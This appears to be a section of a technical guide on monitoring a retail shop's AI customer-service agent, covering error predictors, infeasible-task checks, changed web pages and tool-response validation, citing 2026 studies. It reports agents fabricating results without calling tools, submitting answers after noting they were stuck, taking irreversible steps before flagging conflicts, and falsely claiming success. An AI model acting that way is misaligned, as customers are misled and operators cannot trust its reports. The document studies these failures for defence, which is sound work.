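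Testing an error monitor requires different data from testing a novelty detector. The shop can test a novelty detector if it knows which population each message came from. For an error monitor, staff have to check whether the agent handled each case correctly, and check again when the shop changes the model.

### Predicting wrong answers

Some OOD scores can help to find errors on familiar inputs. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu and colleagues measure how close a language model comes to choosing a different token. The model's last layer has a weight vector w and a bias b for each token, and it combines them with the internal state z to score the tokens. If ĉ is the top-scoring token and c is an alternative, the distance to the point where c would overtake ĉ is

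|(w_ĉ − w_c) · z + b_ĉ − b_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖.

The method, which needs no reference set, scales these distances, averages them over the most likely alternatives and then over the whole answer, and flags answers with a low average.

The team tested it on commonsense and mathematics questions with two models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. Even at 0.78, if you pair a wrong answer with a correct one, the wrong answer looks safer 22% of the time. The advantage over perplexity can also shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, such as refund amounts.

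A probe can predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model answers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models' internal states at the end of the question, using records of which questions each model had answered correctly. For one open model with 20 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC on mathematics was 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly. With the longest reasoning, the model's success rate rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A non-linear probe raised it to 0.76.

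The probes predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did, and the questions that were hard for people differed more from those that were hard for the model as it reasoned longer. The shop should therefore train an error predictor on the agent's recorded mistakes instead of asking staff which messages look hard.

A predictor of an agent's errors can be useful without catching most of them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) used a probe on an early layer to predict which corrupted prompts a model would fail on. The 10% of prompts that the probe rated riskiest contained 16% to 33% of all failures, and the model failed on 58% to 77% of those prompts. If an agent rarely fails, a smaller share of the prompts flagged would lead to failures.

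*At the Edge of Understanding* examines where models stop generalizing by adding typing errors to their inputs. When 5% of the words in multiple-choice exam questions had errors, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67% to 51%, and the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91% to 86%. Typing errors also activated more sparse autoencoder features in the Llama model. In a small model trained on error-free stories, text with an error in every word activated nearly 30% more features than clean text.

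The researchers combined two signs of unfamiliarity into one score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i).

Here x is the model's internal state, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and s is the median reconstruction error in training. z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature was active in training. The score rises when the reconstruction is poor or when rare features are active. The score was almost uncorrelated with Mahalanobis distance and with entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, so the three scores don't all measure a single quantity called novelty.

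Accuracy fell and more features became active across groups of inputs as typing errors increased, but the experiment doesn't show that the individual questions with the highest scores were the ones the model got wrong. Raising an alarm on every misspelled question would also be wasteful, since GPT-5-thinking-nano still answered about six in seven of them correctly.

### Predicting failed runs

An agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, which makes it easy to overrate a failure predictor. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. But its AUROC within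 each task is 0.5, because all runs of the same task get the same score.

The same thing happened in large collections of agent runs. Scores based only on task difficulty had AUROCs of up to 0.945 overall, but 0.5, no better than chance, among runs of the same task. Monitors that watched the early part of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 on that within-task measure. Stopping runs early saved resources only at AUROCs of about 0.84 to 0.93. A novelty score for a customer's message may help the shop decide which messages to send to a person, but it is fixed before the run starts, so it can't show that a particular run is going wrong.

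Signs that an agent will fail often appear late in a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the last step predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85, but none of the signals tested averaged above 0.60 halfway through. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence was about one they later abandoned. The 0.85 was calculated across different tasks, so it may partly reflect task difficulty. Li, Yu and colleagues recommend using final confidence to decide whether to start again. That suits research, but the shop needs a check before the refund is issued, because restarting won't bring the money back.

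False alarms can also make a run worse. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a classifier using uncertainty measures detected failed runs with AUROCs of up to 0.73. Intervening at a random step in runs that would have succeeded lowered their average scores by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for another.

Comparing a run with successful runs of the same task may work better. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that, for 58% of tasks in a large benchmark, successful runs by different models used similar sets of tools. When a model succeeded at a task on some runs and failed on others, the runs that stayed close to the usual path were more likely to succeed. For a missing parcel, the shop's agent normally looks up the order, opens the tracking page and issues the refund. A run that skips the tracking page is unfamiliar and more likely to be wrong.

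### Which to monitor

Novelty is the better thing to detect at launch, when the shop has no record of the agent's mistakes to learn from. Detecting novelty also suits tracking pages, where a wrong date in the agent's reply can look plausible. The shop should expect this approach to flag many inputs that the agent would have handled well.

Predicted error becomes more useful once staff have checked enough runs to train and test a predictor. Unlike a novelty score, it can catch the double refund. If most failures occur on familiar messages, a better novelty score will prevent few of them.

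Both checks are worthwhile for refunds, because the agent can lose money on either kind of input. The novelty check should come first, since a predictor trained on familiar cases may be unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Dario and colleagues recommend the same order for their runway monitors. The shop should measure the combined false alarm rate, because two rates that are acceptable separately may together cause more interruptions than staff can handle.

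## Recognizing tasks the available tools cannot complete

If a faulty update removes the refund tool, a request to refund a cracked mug still passes the scope filter and gets a low novelty score. To detect that the task is infeasible, the agent or the software around it has to compare what the task requires with what the agent has.

### The check

The agent first lists the tools, permissions and data that the task requires. It compares the list with what it has, stops if something essential is missing, and repeats the comparison when a tool or page returns new evidence. After stopping, it decides separately whether to refuse, ask or hand the task over to a person.

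| The refund requires | The agent has | Available? |
|---|---|---|
| The order | The order-lookup tool | Yes |
| The price paid | The order record | Yes, after the lookup |
| Permission to refund that amount | A refund limit well above the price of a mug | Probably; confirm after the lookup |
| A way to send the money back | Nothing, since the update removed the refund tool | No |

The last row is enough to stop the run before the agent looks up the order. The agent can then truthfully tell the customer that it can't issue the refund.

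A missing tool is essential only if no other tool can do the same thing, so the list of what a task requires should name abilities instead of particular tools. An agent without a refund tool can still refund a customer if it has a payments tool that can return money. A tool that issues store credit isn't a substitute, because the customer asked for the money back.

Some gaps appear only during the work. An agent may have the refund tool but learn from the order record that someone else's account bought the mug. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) studied such gaps using coding and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the written task. A single check at the start would therefore miss most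 problems of this kind.

The agent also has to make the comparison before any step it can't undo. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to cancel a flight and rebook it under conditions that contradicted each other. Seven cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

### Making feasible tasks infeasible

To measure how often agents notice a missing tool, researchers need tasks that are certain to be infeasible. Removing a tool at random doesn't guarantee this, since the agent may find another way to complete the task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) presents FeasiGen, a method for finding the tools an agent must have to complete a task.

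FeasiGen has several models attempt the same task and records which tools each successful run used. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools in three successful runs, the essential tools are those in all three:

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃.

FeasiGen then removes C from the tools available for the task. For a missing parcel, one run might use the order lookup, the tracking page and the refund tool. Another might skip the tracking page, and a third might also open the customer's profile. All three use the order lookup and the refund tool, so FeasiGen would remove those two.

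The researchers started with 2,327 tasks from four public collections, each with a fixed list of tools. They used runs by GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to find the essential tools, and ended up with 1,036 infeasible tasks. Two people experienced with such agents examined a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268, about 95%, were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the missing tool's job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary. In two, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up.

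### How often models carried on

Cheng and colleagues gave the infeasible tasks to nine models. The table shows how often each model carried on instead of stopping, which is the miss rate for this kind of check. The averages weight the four collections equally.

| Model | Carried on, average | Carried on, retail and airline tasks | Completed the original tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 35.5% | 51.1% |
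| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 25.2% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 78.5% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 93.5% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 99.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 86.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 91.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 97.2% | 57.9% |

The two models that stopped most reliably also completed the fewest original tasks. They may have stopped needlessly on some of the tasks they failed, but the completion rate doesn't separate needless stops from other failures.

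The retail and airline tasks are the closest to the shop's work, but their figures should be treated with some caution. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed fewer than 20% of the 165 original tasks in this collection, but 107 of those tasks had passed a filter that required all the construction models to succeed. The filtering and the evaluation must therefore have differed in their conditions or in how they counted success.

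Models that carried on often made up a result. In 91 of the 100 cases the researchers examined, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. A shop agent that did this might tell a customer that a refund was on its way without having issued one. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized answers from the public collections. The paper describes the answers as correct, but its totals for these are the same as its totals for all runs that carried on, so it is unclear how many were correct.

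Runs that carried on and failed also used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early, depending on the model.

Reasoning before answering lowered the rate for two mid-sized Qwen models by about 15 percentage points, but raised it from 40% to 45% for the largest. With reasoning, the largest model tended to suggest outside services to the user instead of saying that it lacked the tool.

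### A planner and an executor

Dividing the work between two models reduced the error. A planner breaks the task into steps and identifies the abilities they need, and an executor makes the tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone carried on in 54.6% of infeasible tasks. When GPT-5.5 planned and DeepSeek-V4-Pro executed, the rate fell to 17.5%.

Much of that drop may come from GPT-5.5, which carried on in only 23.5% of tasks on its own. The results with a weaker planner are better evidence for separating planning from execution. Qwen3.5-122B carried on in 57.8% of tasks on its own, but when it served as planner, the rate was 4.1% with GPT-5.5 as executor and 2.6% with GPT-OSS-120B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes a missing ability because the planner has to list what the task needs before any tool is called.

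However, they tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks. A planner that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, so the results don't show how many feasible refunds such a pair would reject.

### What the instructions imply for ordinary use

All the models in the FeasiGen test had instructions to judge whether a task was feasible before starting it. If a required tool was missing, they were to reply only with "STOP" and a description of what was missing. They were not to fill the gap with their own knowledge or with unrelated tools.

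An agent without these instructions would probably carry on more often, though how much more is uncertain, so the range of 23.5% to 73.9% is probably optimistic for the same models in ordinary use. Without any such reminder in the main runs of *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.5 still stopped correctly on 78% of the missing-tool tasks whose complete version it had handled properly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on all of theirs. This is a loose comparison because the two sets of tasks differ, but it shows that some recent models can notice a plainly missing tool without a reminder.

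The shop should include the instructions anyway, since they take only a few lines. Its software can also compare the tools named in a plan with those the agent has, a check that doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

### Testing both versions of a task

An agent can do well on a test of only infeasible tasks by stopping every time. Liu and colleagues avoid this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a tool, a name in the request or an entry in the data, so that the agent should complete one and stop on the other. Asking for clarification also counts as stopping.

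An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, acting on one and stopping on the other. An agent that ignores the tasks' content and acts with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores, both just over 59%. Gemini handled 91% of the feasible tasks correctly and stopped on 65% of the infeasible ones, compared with 77% and 79% for Claude. Missing tools were the easiest problem, with an average score of 67% across the models. The hardest was conflicting evidence, such as a document and a register that give different dates, with an average of 28%.

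The shop can make its own pairs by sending the request about the cracked mug once with the refund tool available and once without it. It can also pair one of the customer's orders with someone else's.

### Recognizing a blocker without acting on it

An agent may notice what blocks a task and still fail to stop properly. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, Salesforce, October 2026) presents a test that scores noticing and stopping separately. The test includes command-line and retail tasks altered to create three kinds of blocked task, along with the feasible originals for comparison.

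| Kind | What blocks the task | Retail example |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | Something the task needs is missing, or the agent can't perform the operation | The item to exchange is not in the order |
| Ambiguous | The requirements conflict or leave too much open | The customer wants to change an item but keep the order cancellable |
| Trap | A problem appears only after the agent has read some data | The order turns out to belong to another customer |

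To meet the strict standard, the agent had to identify the real blocker, avoid making up a result, formally abandon the task itself, and give the correct reason. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in 54 of 64 cases but met the full standard in only 26.

The other 28 cases varied in seriousness. An agent failed the standard if it made up the missing records, and also if it explained the problem correctly but never filed the required notice. The gap therefore overstates how often the agent knowingly carried on despite the problem.

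Other tests found similar behaviour, however. In 45% of the database failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. In *AgentAbstain*, some tasks had a blocker that appeared only in a tool's response. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received that response before carrying on. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly failed to act on what they knew, but receiving the response doesn't prove that an agent recognized the blocker.

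The software around an agent can stop a task when the agent doesn't. In one version of the Salesforce test, this software could abandon a task after checking the state of the environment, and it did so correctly in 53 of 64 blocked cases. Chen and colleagues didn't credit the agent for these because they wanted to measure its own behaviour. A shop would care less about whether the agent or the software stopped an impossible refund, as long as the software didn't also stop feasible ones.

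### Why tuning did not carry over

Chen and colleagues then kept the model the same and tried to improve the agent by changing its harness, which is the software around the model, including prompts, control flow and stopping rules. In each of eight rounds, GPT-5.5 proposed three changed harnesses, and the search kept a new one only if it scored higher on the tuning tasks.

One search rewarded only correct stopping on blocked tasks, while another also rewarded completing feasible ones. On the command-line tasks, the first search raised correct stopping from 45% to 94%, but the team had no complete results on new blocked command-line tasks. For retail, they tested the tuned harnesses on 32 blocked and 32 feasible held-out tasks.

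| Retail harness | Stopped correctly, tuning tasks | Stopped correctly, held-out tasks | Completed feasible held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 27 of 64 | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Tuned for stopping only | 39 of 64 | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Tuned for both | 33 of 64 | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

The search for stopping considered 24 proposals on the same 64 tasks, with one run per task. It could therefore favour changes that suited those tasks or had a lucky run. The agent also failed with every harness on all 11 traps among the 32 held-out blocked tasks. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a small real improvement, and the two extra successes of the harness tuned for both could easily be due to chance.

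Tuning the agent only to stop on infeasible tasks cut the number of feasible tasks it completed by more than half. The tuning search never ran a feasible task, so it couldn't reject changes that damaged ordinary work. The agent didn't abandon any of the 32 feasible tasks but failed them more often, so a team that counted only needless refusals would have missed the damage.

The tuning did improve the agent's judgement of feasibility. The researchers had the model estimate the probability that each held-out task was feasible, without letting the answer affect the run. With the harness tuned for stopping, the AUROC for telling feasible from blocked tasks rose from 0.63 to 0.86, even though the number of correct stops stayed at 8 of 32. This suggests that it might help to ask the model about feasibility separately and have software act on the answer, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

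Asking the agent to reconsider may also help. On the retail tuning tasks, one neutral request to do so corrected 58% of the agent's wrong judgements about feasibility and reversed 2.5% of its correct ones. It also made the agent stop needlessly on 3.5% of the feasible tasks it had judged correctly. The shop could make such a request just before each refund, when a mistake can still be corrected at no cost.

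Training the model may carry over to new kinds of tasks better than tuning its harness. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding questions about real gaps and penalizing irrelevant ones. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. A team that rents its model usually can't train it this way, but it can still tune its prompts and software on pairs of feasible and blocked tasks and keep other pairs, including traps, for the final test.

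## Noticing changed or unfamiliar web pages and interfaces

An agent can have every tool it needs and still fail because a page has changed. A robust agent completes its task despite the change, for instance by finding a delivery date that has moved elsewhere on the page. Detection means noticing the change, whether or not the agent can still complete the task. Most research on changed interfaces measures robustness, so it shows how much a change hurts performance but not how reliably anyone could detect it.

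A page can change in four ways, and each needs a different check.

| What changes | Example for the shop's agent | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The delivery date moves to the other side of the page | Compare the page with a stored screenshot |
| Page structure | New code splits the parcel's status into several elements | Compare the page with a stored structure, or look for required elements |
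| Meaning of an action | A click on a parcel now selects it instead of opening it | Compare the predicted result with the observed one |
| Whether an action takes effect | A page shows "Saved" but the server has saved nothing | Confirm the result from an independent source |

### Checking a page before the agent reads it

A browser represents a web page as a tree of elements, the document object model (DOM). The shop can store the tree of each page it tested and flag a new page if too few of the stored elements have a match. Software testers already use such matching methods because redesigns break their automated tests. *DesignEvo* (2026) lists several, including WATER, which matches elements by their attributes, VISTA, which matches them by appearance, and SFTM, which compares whole trees flexibly. The shop's comparison has to ignore text that differs between parcels. The shop also needs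 a stored page for each delivery status, since the page looks different for a delivered parcel than for one in transit.

A check for required elements covers only what the agent needs, which on the tracking page might be the right parcel number, a status and a labelled date.

Both checks have to read the live page. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 88 of 335 failures to observations that did not match the live interface. For example, one desktop agent's tool always reported the same screen size, regardless of the actual size.

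### Checking what an action did

The simplest way to check an action is to see whether the page changed. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent whose software records a fingerprint of the page before and after each action. The fingerprint includes the page's address, title, number of elements and text length. It ignores moving clocks and rotating pictures, which would interfere with a comparison of screenshots. But the first version covered only the main page, so it reported no change after a successful click inside an embedded frame, and the agent abandoned an action that had worked. It also missed text that was replaced by other text of the same length, such as "3 June" becoming "5 June" on the tracking page. Han fixed the second problem for certain actions by also comparing a hash, a short code computed from the text.

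A click may change the page but open the wrong thing, so a changed page doesn't prove that the action succeeded. *Q-Reflector* (2026) therefore asks a model to predict what a correct action should produce, using only the screen before the action, and then to compare that prediction with the screen afterwards. But the model receives both screens at once, so the outcome could still influence its prediction. A deployed system could avoid this by asking for the prediction before it runs the action.

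The comparison also needs more than two possible results. *EchoPath* (2026) uses four: succeeded, progressed, pending and blocked. "Pending" lets a slow page finish loading before anyone treats it as broken. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) notes that in rare cases a correct click changes nothing visible, such as when choosing a colour before drawing.

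Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained a model to write the expected effect of each action and judge at the next step whether the screen matches. Training penalized wrongly reporting success four times as heavily as wrongly reporting failure. The trained model, which has 7 billion parameters, took 2.4 seconds per step, compared with 1.3 for the model it was built on. The training assumed that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged, so it did not cover clicks that lead to the wrong page.

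For actions with lasting effects, the shop needs evidence from outside the page. After a refund, for example, its software can check that the refund is in the order database.

### The redesigned tracking page

Suppose the old tracking page showed "Delivered 3 June" under the parcel number. The new one shows "Estimated 2 June" there and lists the actual delivery date further down. The table gives the likely result of each page check for this redesign and five other changes.

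| Change | Stored structure | Stored screenshot | Required elements | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layout with the estimated date in the old place | Alarm | Alarm | Depends on the rule | No alarm |
| The two dates and their labels trade places in the old layout | No alarm | No alarm | Depends on the rule | No alarm |
| A large seasonal banner | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
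| New code with the same look | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| "Delivered" becomes "Handed over" | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| The "Show details" button stops working | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

Comparing the redesigned page with a stored structure or screenshot raises an alarm, but a harmless banner would also raise one. If the delivery company keeps the layout and only swaps the dates, neither comparison detects the change. The prediction check misses both harmful date changes because the agent expects a tracking page with a status and a date, and both versions of the page match that description.

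A check that the page contains "Delivered" and a date also passes, because both are still there. A better check is that the date the agent is about to report appears next to "Delivered". This catches the mistake in either layout and lets the agent continue if it has found the right date. It will still raise a false alarm when the company rewords the label or a customer's page appears in another language.

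The order database holds only the dispatch date, so it can't confirm the delivery date. A delivery date earlier than the dispatch date or later than today must be wrong. Structured data from the delivery company would be a better source, if the company offers it.

### StressWeb

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such changes harm web agents' performance. The researchers generated ten working websites, including a shop, a calendar and a food delivery service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Each of eight models released in 2025 attempted every task on the undisturbed sites and under six kinds of disturbance. The models received screenshots, the page's code and a history of their actions, and could take up to 100 steps. Scripts checked the state of the page at set checkpoints in each task.

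| Condition | What the researchers changed | Checkpoints passed, average of eight models | Checkpoints passed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Nothing | 54% | 55.5% |
| Noise | Added decoy elements and broke up text in the page's code | 50% | 49.6% |
| Chaos | Resized, rotated and moved elements | 46% | 49.1% |
| Failure | Made actions fail at random, with probability 0.35 | 46% | 45.5% |
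| Pop-up | Interrupted the task with pop-up windows | 43% | 39.8% |
| Explained remap | Required a double click for some actions, with a notice on the page | 31% | 29.0% |
| Silent remap | Required a double click, with no notice | 26% | 23.4% |

The silent remap did the most harm. After it, a single click only selected an item, and the agent had to discover that a double click opened it. GPT-5.2's average step count rose from 66 to 96, close to the limit. The notice helped less than one might expect, although Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39% of checkpoints with it and 29% without.

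Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions. They averaged 7.0 steps on the undisturbed sites and 7.7 with the silent remap, so the change was easy for a person to work out.

The agents also reported success when they had failed, even on undisturbed sites. Under the remaps, the number of claimed successes rose to as much as 5.3 times the actual number. An operator who relied on the agents' own reports would have missed many of these failures.

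### False reports of success in newer models

The same problem appears in models from late 2025 and 2026. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on seven websites, each once normally and once with a change that a competent user could work around. They scored each run on the data the site stored, not what the page displayed. The changes lowered pass rates by 18 to 28 percentage points for six agents that read pages as text, using models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the model, 54% to 85% of the changed runs that the agent declared finished had failed.

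One kind of change made the site show a false success message while leaving its data unchanged. The agents failed 70% of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online order, received the false message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Reopening the order would have shown that the return had not been recorded, so the shop's software should reopen the order whenever the agent reports a refund.

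On 140 of the tasks, people's first-attempt success rate fell from 76% to 66% when the sites were changed, and they used more actions and somewhat more time.

### Repeated actions as an alarm

An agent often keeps clicking after its clicks have stopped working, so an operator might raise an alarm when it takes the same action twice in a row. Bai and colleagues counted the runs that contained such a repeat.

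| Condition | Longest series | Total repeats | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent remap | 92 | 4,874 | 96.0% |
| Explained remap | 65 | 4,588 | 96.6% |
| Failure | 28 | 2,462 | 83.2% |
| Chaos | 44 | 1,659 | 72.5% |
| Undisturbed | 54 | 1,599 | 58.4% |

The alarm would catch 96% of runs under the silent remap, but it would also go off in 58.4% of undisturbed runs. If 10 of every 1,000 runs met a changed click, the alarm would flag about 10 of those and 578 of the other 990, so fewer than 2% of alarms would reflect a real change. Many of the other alarms might still help the shop find runs in trouble, because the agents often failed on undisturbed sites too.

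Requiring a longer series of repeats should reduce false alarms, since the remaps roughly tripled the total number of repeats. A limit high enough to prevent every false alarm would miss most changes, because one undisturbed run repeated an action 54 times. Some repeats are normal, such as scrolling through a long page.

The alarm is more specific if it also requires that the page has not changed. In 29 of 100 runs that *BrowserForge* (2026) examined, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times with no effect. But the alarm then depends on measuring page changes correctly. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found that cosmetic changes had been counted as page changes. After correction, an alarm for two steps without a change would go off 5,910 times instead of 5,321. The silent remap might never set off such an alarm if the page highlights the item that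 each click selects.

Stopping the agent may not help either. Han tried ending a run after six steps without a change, which stopped one task that would have succeeded and made no failing task succeed. Telling the agent that nothing had changed also failed. The model acknowledged these notes but kept repeating the action, and all ten looping tasks in the test stayed unsolved.

Agents can also fail without repeating an action, and an alarm for repeats would miss those failures. Zhang, Xue and colleagues gave models an unchanged screen along with a record showing that they had just acted. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action in 11% of cases and chose a correct recovery in 22%. In most of the rest, it apparently took a different wrong action. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check its actions repeated the failed action in 16% of cases but chose a correct recovery in 53%.

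### Ordinary noise and differences between users

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents under common disturbances such as pop-ups, slow loading, incoming calls and misleading labels. Six of the agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. The test covered 42 kinds of disturbance and 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on phones. Each agent had three attempts at a task and solved it if any attempt succeeded. The share of tasks solved fell for every agent, by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its undisturbed level. Timing disturbances reduced success by 35% and purely visual ones by 16%. Comparing screenshots to detect changes could therefore raise many alarms about the changes that reduce success least.

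The study also shows why an unusual series of clicks is a poor warning sign. The researchers counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an agent's disturbed run into its undisturbed one, then divided by the length of the undisturbed run. Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, or about four edits for every five steps in the undisturbed run. The agent that solved the most tasks under disturbance deviated most, averaging 1.34, because it often tried another route, while the agent that solved the fewest deviated least. A skipped tool call is probably a better warning sign than an unusual order of clicks.

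Pages can also differ between users without any redesign. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, filled simulated phone apps with content tailored to different users but kept the apps' structure the same. Six open-weight agents completed 48% to 54% of tasks on average, but only 17% to 26% of tasks succeeded for every user. The agents' completion rate for intermediate goals was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on screens with personal content than on shared screens.

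In recordings of real phone use, one customer wanted an order's delivery status, but the agent chose the shop's name instead of the "Track package" button. The shop should therefore collect reference pages from many customers. If it stores pages from only one test account, the page for an account with several open orders may look like a redesign.

### Tests that measure detection

In *GEM* (2025), Wu, Cheng and colleagues first tested how well five existing novelty scores detected unfamiliar inputs to agents that operate phones, computers and browsers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs, the best score missed 32% of unfamiliar inputs from browsers, 46% from computers and 49% from phones.

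Their own method takes an embedding e of the screenshot and the user's instruction together, from inside the agent's model. It measures the distance from the centre c of the normal embeddings:

d = ‖e − c‖.

The distances for normal inputs form several groups, so the method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each. It accepts an input if its distance d is within a chosen number of standard deviations of any group's mean, and flags it otherwise. Accuracy was 100% on five of eight collections of unfamiliar inputs and 90% to 99% on the other three.

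Those results are weak evidence about detecting redesigned pages. The normal inputs all came from one collection of Android screens, and the unfamiliar ones came from other collections, including desktop and web screens. A detector could tell many of the unfamiliar screens from the normal ones by their shape or by how researchers collected them. The method also did badly with some models. With OS-Atlas, accuracy on the phone collections was 33%. Wu, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the model having already trained on most of those collections.

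A large distance also does not mean that the agent will fail. On normal screens, the agent tended to act correctly more often when the input was far from the centre. Sending flagged inputs to GPT-4o raised the share of correct steps from 49% to 59% in a mixed test, but part of that gain may come from using a stronger model.

*TimeWarp* (2026) would provide a better test because it includes six versions of each website, with designs ranging from the early web to modern ones. Treating one version as normal and the others as unfamiliar would show whether a detector flags a redesign of the same site.

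The shop can run a smaller test on its own tracking pages. It can save the pages of a few hundred parcels and make edited copies, some with the dates swapped and others with only a banner added. It can then measure the miss rate on the copies with swapped dates, and the false alarm rate on the unedited pages and the copies with banners, because the agent can read those correctly.

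## Checking what tools and APIs return

Software can check a tool's response more easily than a web page because the response usually has named fields. A response can still be wrong without any error message, which researchers call a silent error. An order lookup might return another customer's order, an old record or an empty list, and the agent may use that result to decide on a refund.

### One order lookup

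Suppose a customer opens a chat from the page for order 4417 and asks for a refund on a broken lamp that cost $49.99. The agent calls the order-lookup tool, and the shop's software checks the response before adding it to the context. It runs the cheapest checks first:

1. **Transport and error status.** The call finished in time, and neither the status code nor the response reports an error. The software has to read both, because an API can send an error message under HTTP code 200, which means success. In a demonstration by Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, a rejected bank transfer came back this way.
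2. **Schema.** The response matches a machine-readable description of its fields and types. For example, the price is present and is a number.
3. **Allowed values and relations.** The status is one the shop uses, the price is no more than $1,000 (the shop's most expensive product), the delivery date is not before the dispatch date, and the items and postage add up to the total.
4. **Agreement with the request.** The response is about order 4417, the order belongs to this customer, and it contains a lamp.
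5. **Freshness.** The record is recent enough. If the agent issued a refund a minute ago, a record that doesn't show it is out of date.
6. **A second source.** The payment company's record shows the same amount.
7. **A model's judgement.** A language model reads the response with the conversation and decides whether it is plausible.

The table shows how two faulty responses would fare. In one, the API gives the price in cents, as 4999, and the software reads it as dollars. In the other, the API returns an empty list with a success code.

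| Check | Price of 4999 | Empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and error status | Passes | Passes |
| Schema | Passes, since 4999 is a number | Passes, since an empty list is a list |
| Allowed values and relations | Fails the $1,000 limit | Passes, since there are no values to check |
| Agreement with the request | Passes | Fails, since the customer came from the order's page |
| Freshness | Passes | Can't be checked without a timestamp |
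| Second source | Fails, since the customer paid $49.99 | Fails, since a payment exists |
| Model's judgement | Probably fails | Uncertain |

The price limit catches the lamp but misses a $1.20 light bulb, because the bulb's price arrives as 120 and $120 is a plausible price for a product. Checking that the items add up to the order total doesn't help either, because every amount, including the total, is 100 times too large. Checking the payment record would reveal both errors.

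An empty list can be correct, such as when a customer mistypes an order number, so the software has to check the result against information it already has. *SilentProbe* (2026) found commercial APIs that return no results and a success code for search terms they don't accept. One job-search API accepted "part_time" but returned nothing for "internship". When an API described its accepted terms only in prose, 33 altered requests failed silently and 15 got an accurate response. None failed silently when the terms were in a form that software could check.

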